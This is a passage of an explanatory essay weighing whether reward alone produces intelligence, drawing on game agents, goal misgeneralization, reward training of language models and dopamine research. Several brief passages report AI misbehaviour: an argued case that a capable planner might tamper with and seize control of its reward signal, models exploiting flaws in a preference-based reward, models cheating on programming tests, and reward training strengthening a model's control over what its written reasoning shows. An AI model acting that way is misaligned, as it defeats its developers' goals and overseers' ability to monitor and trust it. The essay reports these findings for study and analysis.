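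In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. Nobody taught it any openings, but during training it discovered and frequently played the 12 openings most common among human players.

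AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still did an enormous amount of computation, especially in training, but it had learned which positions were worth examining. This is at least part of the understanding McCarthy found missing in chess programs.

The program's designers gave it the built-in rules and search that Roitblat pointed to, as well as a network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board. The rules helped greatly because they let the program try out any sequence of moves in a perfect copy of the game, whereas a squirrel has no perfect copy of the woods in which to rehearse a jump.

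DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. By Sutton's "domain-independent" definition, most of the intelligence is therefore in the training method and the search rather than in what any one network has learned.

### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to train a single agent to play many games. They built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere". A player earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is satisfied, and a two-minute game has 900 steps. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a coded statement of its goal. It never observes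 its reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of these games did not produce a capable agent. The researchers added several things:

- A program chose the training tasks. It kept a task only if the agent usually did better than a player acting at random but seldom scored highly already.
- The first two generations of agents had a different reward, which paid them for achieving a goal and then for undoing it. This encouraged them to explore.
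- Each later generation began by learning to imitate the best agent of the one before.
- The network's design reflected the logical structure of the goals, and it also learned to predict which of the relevant relations currently held.

Early agents trained without the task selection and the exploration reward failed to learn any meaningful policy. In a later generation, removing the task selection lowered performance on the agents' weaker games by about 65%.

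The fifth-generation agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played in training. On 42 hand-written tasks, it averaged 585 points out of 900.

Some of the agent's behaviour was more surprising than its scores. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that couldn't occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and climbed up it. Stooke and colleagues say it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of disturbing things when stuck. In another test, it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute, found a layout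 that worked, and stopped.

The agent received no reward specifically for building a ramp or experimenting, so these behaviors are the kind of unrequested ability that the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers picked out individual episodes, which show that the agent could do these things, not how reliably it did them.

### Adapting within minutes

Two years later, DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) described AdA, an agent that acted in a new version of XLand where objects could combine. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn both into a purple cube. The agent often couldn't see these rules and had to discover them by experiment. Its weights were fixed after training, but it attempted each task several times and remembered its earlier attempts.

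On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did. Pairs of agents with a shared goal also learned to divide the work within a few attempts at a new task, although they received no specific reward for doing so.

AdA had extra help similar to the 2021 agent's. Its tasks were selected automatically, its memory could look back at particular past moments, and it began by imitating a smaller teacher agent that had itself learned from scratch. It also learned to predict its future rewards. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA received its previous reward as an input. Agents with networks of the same size but a simpler kind of memory did not adapt.

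AdA failed at one task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, while people presumably already had years of experience pushing things with sticks.

Such research still depends on choosing the right tasks. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) calls automatic curricula one of the most prominent ways to train agents for tasks that nobody specified in advance.

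### Diamonds in Minecraft

In the video game *Minecraft*, a player who wants a diamond has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) presented Dreamer, the first program to do this from scratch without human recordings or a curriculum. With the same settings, Dreamer also did better than specialised methods across more than 150 other tasks.

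Dreamer has three neural networks. The world model compresses each image the agent receives into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from that code. It also learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. The actor chooses actions and learns from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. The critic estimates the reward that would follow those 16 steps.

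In each game, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. The game was also easier in some ways, since blocks broke faster than usual and the agent could craft an item with a single action.

Those intermediate rewards mattered because Dreamer discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, and *Minecraft* runs at 20 steps a second. A reward of 1 that is a minute away is therefore worth about 0.03 now, and one that is ten minutes away is worth about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. An agent that started with nothing and was rewarded only for the diamond would have had almost no reason to cut down a tree. Silver and colleagues call intermediate rewards an essential part of the problem when an agent has a very long stream of experience, so these rewards don't contradict their hypothesis. But they make the diamond weaker evidence for it,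 because Dreamer was rewarded directly for making items along the way, such as a pickaxe. It learned without direct reward how to get from one item to the next, for example by recognising trees and digging down to find iron.

Dreamer also relied heavily on prediction. When Hafner and colleagues removed different training signals from the world model, they found that Dreamer depended mainly on reconstructing its observations, and less on predicting reward. The 2021 paper allows for this, but the finding is harder to reconcile with a reading of "reward is enough" in which the agent learns to perceive from the reward itself.

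*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor to Dreamer that no longer learns from scratch. The agent first imitates recorded human play, then improves by reinforcement learning inside its world model. A sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks needed to obtain a diamond.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is taking the opposite approach. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned "superlearner" that would have no pretraining and would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. According to Kahn, investors valued the company at $5 billion in April 2026, and it has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also worked on XLand. The company's plan depends on the learning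 conjecture being right, but its valuation is evidence only of investors' confidence.

### The coin at the end of the level

These results concern which skills reward produces. An agent can acquire the skills, however, without coming to pursue the thing that earned the reward.

In *CoinRun*, a video game with automatically generated levels, the player runs and jumps past monsters and gaps and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the far right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents to play the game well and then moved the coin. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

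In training, going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward on every level, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other, and "keep going right" is probably easier to learn than "find the coin". When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much less common. An agent that always headed for the end and missed the coin in half of those levels would lose only 1% of its reward, but a loss of about that size was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

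In another of their experiments, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When the researchers then made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for, having learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves.

William James's test for purpose would have shown that the *CoinRun* agent was not after the coin. Its earlier behaviour could be described equally well as seeking the coin or as seeking the end of the level. Moving the coin, like moving the robot vacuum cleaner's dock, separates the two descriptions, and the second now predicts the agent's behaviour better. By Sutton's 2016 account, reaching the end was therefore the agent's goal, even though its designers had rewarded it for getting the coin.

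### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, generalised this point in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argues that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever was going on inside the agent shortly before the reward arrived, and is not by nature something the agent seeks.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, not the button, so the reward strengthens its responses to those. The robot may come to seek tidiness, full bins, or something without a name. Turner sees no reason to expect it to seek button presses unless it has often been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button. A clever robot might even avoid pressing the button itself, foreseeing that this would change what it cares about. Many people avoid heroin for the same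 reason, although they know it would feel good.

The 2021 XLand agent fits this account well. It never observed its reward, so it could hardly have been seeking the signal. It also picked up habits that didn't clearly increase its average reward in the games where they appeared. For example, in a game with two equally useful spheres, agents later in training increasingly chose the one that the other player wasn't after.

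Defenders of the usual language reply that "the agent maximises reward" describes the agent's job. Designers choose a number that measures what they want, keep the training methods and agents that score well on it, and replace those that don't. This is a fair description of how the field works, but selecting by score can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the end of the level when both score the same.

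Another reply is that "reward" often refers to things in the world, such as food and water, each assigned a number for how much it is worth. In this sense, an animal that consistently trades food off against water is maximising reward, even if it has no interest in any signal in its brain. Turner has much less to disagree with if the word means this, though *CoinRun* remains a problem because the agents didn't consistently seek the coin either.

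The most substantial reply is that the role of reward depends on how an agent is built. AlphaZero searches for moves with a good predicted result every time it plays, so reward plays a direct part in its choices. Dreamer's actor learns from predicted rewards but chooses actions without planning ahead when it plays. AdA receives its last reward as an input and can adjust to it. Turner's description fits an agent that has only trained responses, and he treats idealised planners as an exception. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable planner that has to work out where its reward comes from would probably consider that the signal itself might be what counts. It could test this by interfering with the signal, and might then try to take control of it.

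Turner is clearly right that training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it, and *CoinRun* alone shows this. It is much less certain that capable agents won't pursue reward. That probably depends on whether they plan, what they can observe and what happened to be rewarded in training.

### What is left of "maximisation"

The reward-is-enough hypothesis treats abilities as means by which an agent maximises reward. When the *CoinRun* agent runs past the coin, it isn't maximising reward, but it can still jump over gaps. It has this ability because jumping over gaps used to bring reward. This explanation appeals to the agent's past, just as a biologist explains an animal's eyes by what they did for its ancestors.

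Silver and colleagues can accept most of this. They defined a good agent by how well it does in its environment and did not claim that it thinks about reward. They could also say that moving the coin puts the agent in a different environment. But generalisation is one of the seven abilities they expect reward to produce, and the *CoinRun* agent's running and jumping generalised but its pursuit of the coin did not.

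Sutton and Javed's complaint about frozen models suggests a better defence. The researchers had stopped training the agents before they moved the coin. An agent that kept learning would have stopped getting reward for running to the end, and would probably have gone back to looking for coins. On this view, the whole learning process maximises reward over time, and a frozen policy is only what that process has produced so far. The defence works if mistakes do little harm and reward keeps arriving, but not if an agent makes an irreversible mistake in an unfamiliar situation.

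This hardly affects the learning conjecture, which predicts abilities and not motives, but it matters more to designers. A household robot trained on cleanliness may become an excellent cleaner, but its designer can't infer from its record that it will pursue cleanliness in a house unlike those it trained in.

### From narrow environments to rich ones

Silver and colleagues argue that if winning was enough to produce many specialised abilities in an environment as simple as Go, reward in richer environments such as the natural world could produce more of them, and perhaps ultimately all.

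Single results from narrow environments provide little evidence about the "reward is enough" hypothesis. AlphaZero didn't learn to talk, but this isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because talking wouldn't have helped it win games. Its success is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because its environment was so simple.

A more informative test is to make an environment richer and see what changes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and that larger networks gained more from the variety. A bigger network could help less if the tasks were too simple. These trends are in the direction that Silver and colleagues predict. But all the tasks came from one set of building blocks, and AdA's inability to use one tool suggests that agents don't go far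 beyond the variety they are given.

Another obstacle is the amount of experience these agents need. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of continuous play at 30 steps a second, the rate at which its world ran. A robot can't train for that long, so it would have to learn much faster or do most of its learning in simulation. Sutton and Javed don't expect simulation to be enough, because they think no simulator comes close to the complexity of the world. In Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

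These environments also did not give most of the seven abilities an equal chance to appear. XLand required perception, memory, exploration and some social skill, and its agents developed all of these to some degree. But players had no way to speak to each other, so XLand could not test whether reward alone would lead them to language.

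## Language models trained first on prediction and then on reward

XLand's agents learned by trial and error in a world without words. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict a vast amount of human-written text, and then their developers train them by reward. The most capable AI systems of 2026 learn in this order, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from reward.

### The two stages

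In pretraining, a model reads web pages, books and computer code and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Suppose a sentence begins "The squirrel buried the" and the next token is "nut". If the model gave "nut" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss rises to 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

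The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "Paris", or with a question about Spain, as a quiz would. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a person, or a second model trained to predict people's judgements. In mathematics and programming, it can be a short program that checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code. Researchers call such scores verifiable rewards.

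Raschka summarizes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. If that is right, reward training mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

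### What pretrained models can show about reward

These systems can't settle whether reward is sufficient for intelligence, since none of them learned from reward alone. Their success doesn't show that reward is insufficient either. Developers pretrain on text because it works well, and nobody has trained a system on reward alone as extensively in an equally rich world. A defender of the 2021 hypothesis could also count pretraining as innate knowledge, like the knowledge that lets a newborn gazelle run from a lion.

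But language models do provide evidence about whether a particular ability requires reward. If a base model can translate, then a system can learn to translate without trial and error. If a model starts checking its own work only after reward training begins, then reward is at least one way to produce that habit and may be the only practical one.

Patel describes pretraining as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. The reward for each token would be the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If this description is right, even translation is a product of reward, and language models are excellent evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because nobody chose that reward with translation in mind. However, Silver and colleagues treated prediction as a rival to reward.

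A better objection is that people wrote the training text. If people acquired language and arithmetic because these abilities helped them gain reward, a model that learns them from human writing shows only that they can be copied without reward.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped training on examples of good answers and trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, but didn't tell it how to reason. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.

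The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. Training then gave each answer a score, its advantage, by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

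The method therefore depends heavily on what the base model can already do. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a correct one 56% of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, that falls to 1.6%. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts, so reward would have nothing to strengthen. This is the problem Roitblat raised with the mouse in the cave, and pretraining lets language models avoid it.

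Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. It also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level science questions.

The model's solutions grew longer during training, and it used hundreds or thousands of tokens on a problem. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often, and partway through an algebra problem it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started over. The reward depended only on answers and format, so checking is the kind of ability that Silver and colleagues predict will develop without being directly rewarded, unless the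 base model already had it.

The reward also failed to produce some things people wanted. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was limited at writing and answering general questions. To address these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with examples of readable reasoning and further rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

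### Many attempts at each problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether reward training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

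The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The reward-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. In another experiment, a model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

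Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the base model had solved, and for 24 out of 25 they found at least one with correct reasoning. In programming, a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the reward-trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced them. Some of the base models' own correct solutions were long and reflective, so training on reward may have made checking common without introducing it. The study used different base models from DeepSeek's, though.

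*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) concludes that reward training is "not merely reranking" and genuinely improves models. Yue and colleagues took most of their reward-trained mathematics models from that project. The two papers disagree partly about what should count as a new ability.

McCarthy's definition supports *SimpleRL-Zoo* here. A student who hands in 256 different answers, one of them correct, has not solved the problem, because she can't tell which one is correct. A base model is in the same position unless something else can pick out its correct answer. A proof checker or a good set of program tests can do that, but most problems have no such check. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

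Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If reward training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it will succeed in more than one attempt in three. The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the training has given it the ability to write the proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would contain the right answer, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows.

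Their results still count against a strong form of the learning conjecture, in which reward keeps adding abilities for as long as training lasts. In their experiments, reward training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, expanded it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. It finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reward to consolidate what the model has learned. Models from three families improved both when given one attempt at each problem and when given 256. Reward training therefore need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't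 show that reward alone can expand that range.

More training might have changed the result. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had only 832 steps of reward training, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They leave open whether reward-trained models would eventually overtake their base models. They also suggest that models need to interact with an environment over many turns to get new kinds of experience. AlphaZero did this, since each move led to a position it might never have encountered. A model that writes one answer to each question on a fixed list mostly encounters its own text.

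### Rewards at random

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on their answers. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the model's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

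A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. One explanation of the gain is that the training method caps each update in a way that favors tokens that are already likely. If an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth, a token at 0.8 can go up to 0.96, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Training may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen often reasons in code, which works well for mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It adds that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so the starting score may have been misleadingly low.

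Another explanation is memorization. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a model from Meta's Llama family. The Qwen model had probably seen many of them in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The gains largely vanished on a competition held in 2025, after the model's release, which fits this explanation. Llama models gained little or got worse. But *Checking the Checkers* cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and calls the cause unsettled.

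These experiments show that a higher score after reward training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless researchers also train a copy with random rewards and test both on new problems. They don't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards were useless.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model has already learned from pretraining. It gave copies of a model, taken at successive points in training, either correct or random rewards. The earliest copies barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones, which suggests that they had relevant knowledge but couldn't readily use it. After a further stage of training that often follows pretraining, some copies reached high accuracy even with random rewards. Correct rewards therefore made the most difference to the copies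 in between, which knew enough to benefit from them but couldn't yet do well without them.

### Dividing the credit

OpenAI has measured the loss of its base models on some of its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this figure to compare models and to set limits on how capable they become. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. His figures include these, as reported by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the dispute:

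| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

o1 and o3 were trained to reason at length before answering. Their index scores were 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was larger and predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower than o3.

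The pace of progress fits this account. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running post begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reward training caused both speed-ups, with Anthropic adopting it later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with the research.

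Kaplan's figures are evidence against the idea that reward training contributes little, but they don't measure what share of a model's intelligence comes from reward. Any figure for that share would hold only for a particular base model, just as the value of the crate robot's planner depended on its arm. Reward training added little to early copies of a model and a lot to later ones.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out any steps, as a person might multiply 17 by 24 in her head. Models did this better when their base models had lower perplexity, and some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a different ability, a model's control over what its written reasoning shows, as could training on text written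 by other models.

So reward seems not to be the main source of unwritten reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long, self-checking solutions became common only with reward. Wang and colleagues were studying how easily people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, not where intelligence comes from. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn to reason only when they are rewarded for right answers.

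### Whether human data is reaching its limit

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that training on prediction could bring little further progress, because the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was "rapidly approaching a limit". They wrote that developers had used most of the high-quality data or soon would, and that progress that relied on human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". Agents would therefore have to generate new data by acting in the world.

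OpenAI's figures supported them at the time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's base models, except for the larger GPT-4.5, hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training done after the base model was built.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5.

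Some of the earlier plateau may be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how GPT-4o splits text into tokens. If each token contains 25% more text, a model that predicts text equally well will have a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.80. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of code.

These figures appear to refute the prediction that further pretraining would bring little improvement. The claim about *human* data could still be true, because the figures don't show what the newer models learned from. If much of their training data was code that earlier models had written, run and corrected, the speed-up would be an example of what Silver and Sutton wanted. To settle the matter, a company would have to train a new model on human text alone and publish its loss.

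Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using a proof-checking system to check which ones were valid. They also cite DeepSeek's praise of reinforcement learning, but don't mention there that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had first learned from a huge body of human text. In both cases, earlier learning from people's work made the later trial and error productive.

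Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that depend on people's opinions. If an expert scores a cake recipe without baking it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as whether someone who ate the cake enjoyed it. DeepSeek found a practical problem with rewards based on opinion. When it trained its language model for too long on scores from a model of people's preferences, the language model learned to exploit flaws in the scores. But rewards based on consequences can also be exploited. The Chinese commentary on Kaplan's figures cites research in which Anthropic's models learned to cheat on programming tasks, where the reward came from running the code.

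Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. When DeepSeek made its model keep to one language, the model performed slightly worse. This is only a weak hint in favour of their view, because the model was still using human languages.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" takes its most interesting argument from history. An agent trained to copy human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Getting better at predicting the old texts would not have revealed that they were wrong, because that took experiments. This is a good argument that somebody has to test ideas against the world, but it doesn't show that the language model has to do so by trial and error for reward. People could run the experiments and publish the results, and the next model could learn from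 those.

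## Evidence from animals and people

Language models learn from text by people who already had the abilities in question, so testing the reward-is-enough hypothesis fully requires investigating how people and other animals got them. Silver and colleagues say that natural intelligence serves reward too. They give experimental evidence from animals in only one sentence, which cites two studies of perception.

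### Seeing what pays

In the first study, *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to look at two striped patterns and turn a wheel to pick the one with stripes closer to vertical. A correct choice earned milkshake. Under one rule, every correct choice earned the same amount. Under another, more vertical patterns earned more. Under a third, more horizontal patterns earned more, although the mouse still had to pick the more vertical of the two. The patterns were equally common under all three rules, so a mouse that only tried to see accurately had no reason to change how it saw.

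Grujic and colleagues assumed that more precise vision uses more energy, and calculated how a mouse should divide a limited amount of precision among patterns at different angles. As predicted, the mice's relative precision shifted toward near-vertical patterns when those earned more reward, and toward horizontal ones when those did. A poor division of precision could have reduced their reward by 10 to 20%.

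The second study, *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023), asked people to pick the more diagonal of two patterns. Diagonal patterns were rare. In some sessions people earned a fixed sum for each correct answer, and in others they earned more for more diagonal patterns. If all mistakes cost the same, it is best to see the common patterns sharply. But this leads people to confuse rare patterns whose angles are quite far apart, and those mistakes are expensive when pay depends on the angle. In those sessions, people should therefore move some precision to the rare diagonals.

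The 25 participants did so. After training with variable pay, they also reproduced diagonal angles more consistently and other angles less consistently. In another experiment, with 61 people, this change appeared only in the parts of the visual field where they had trained, which suggests it happened at an early stage of vision. The statistical evidence for these changes was modest.

In both studies the researchers fixed the reward before they saw the behaviour, so the results are better evidence than a reward fitted afterwards. The results also count against the rival idea that perception always aims at accuracy. But the mice and people could already see, so the experiments show that reward adjusts vision in one kind of task, not that the pursuit of reward produces vision, let alone language. Mice also don't maximise reward in every task. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational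 decisions in mice* (Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues, 2021), mice did a task with a known best solution, and their choices moved away from it as the costs and benefits changed.

### Dopamine and errors in prediction

The best-known evidence that brains learn from reward comes from dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired briefly when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

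Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had developed a learning rule in the early 1980s that produces this pattern. The learner keeps an estimate $V_t$ of its future reward and corrects it at each step by the prediction error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. A trained monkey expects nothing before the light and a reward of 1 after it. The errors are:

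| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | 1 | −1 |

Through the same process, capturing a chess piece can reinforce a move long before the game ends. The process also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and researchers then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

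The neurons responded in the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice, as expected if the brain converts different rewards into one number. That number depends on more than the average amount of juice. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compared two gambles that each gave monkeys an average of 0.65 ml, one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml and the other between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. The monkeys' choices implied a higher utility for the second gamble. A computer model that learned from their dopamine responses also assigned it a higher value.

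These findings make it plausible that animals learn partly by a method that AI researchers also use. They provide less evidence about how much of intelligence comes from that method, because the tasks were simple and the researchers supplied the juice used as a reward.

### Does dopamine signal something else?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn by working backwards from an event to its possible causes. A mouse that has just found food can search its memory for what came before the food, which is easier than predicting the results of everything it sees. On this theory, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning.

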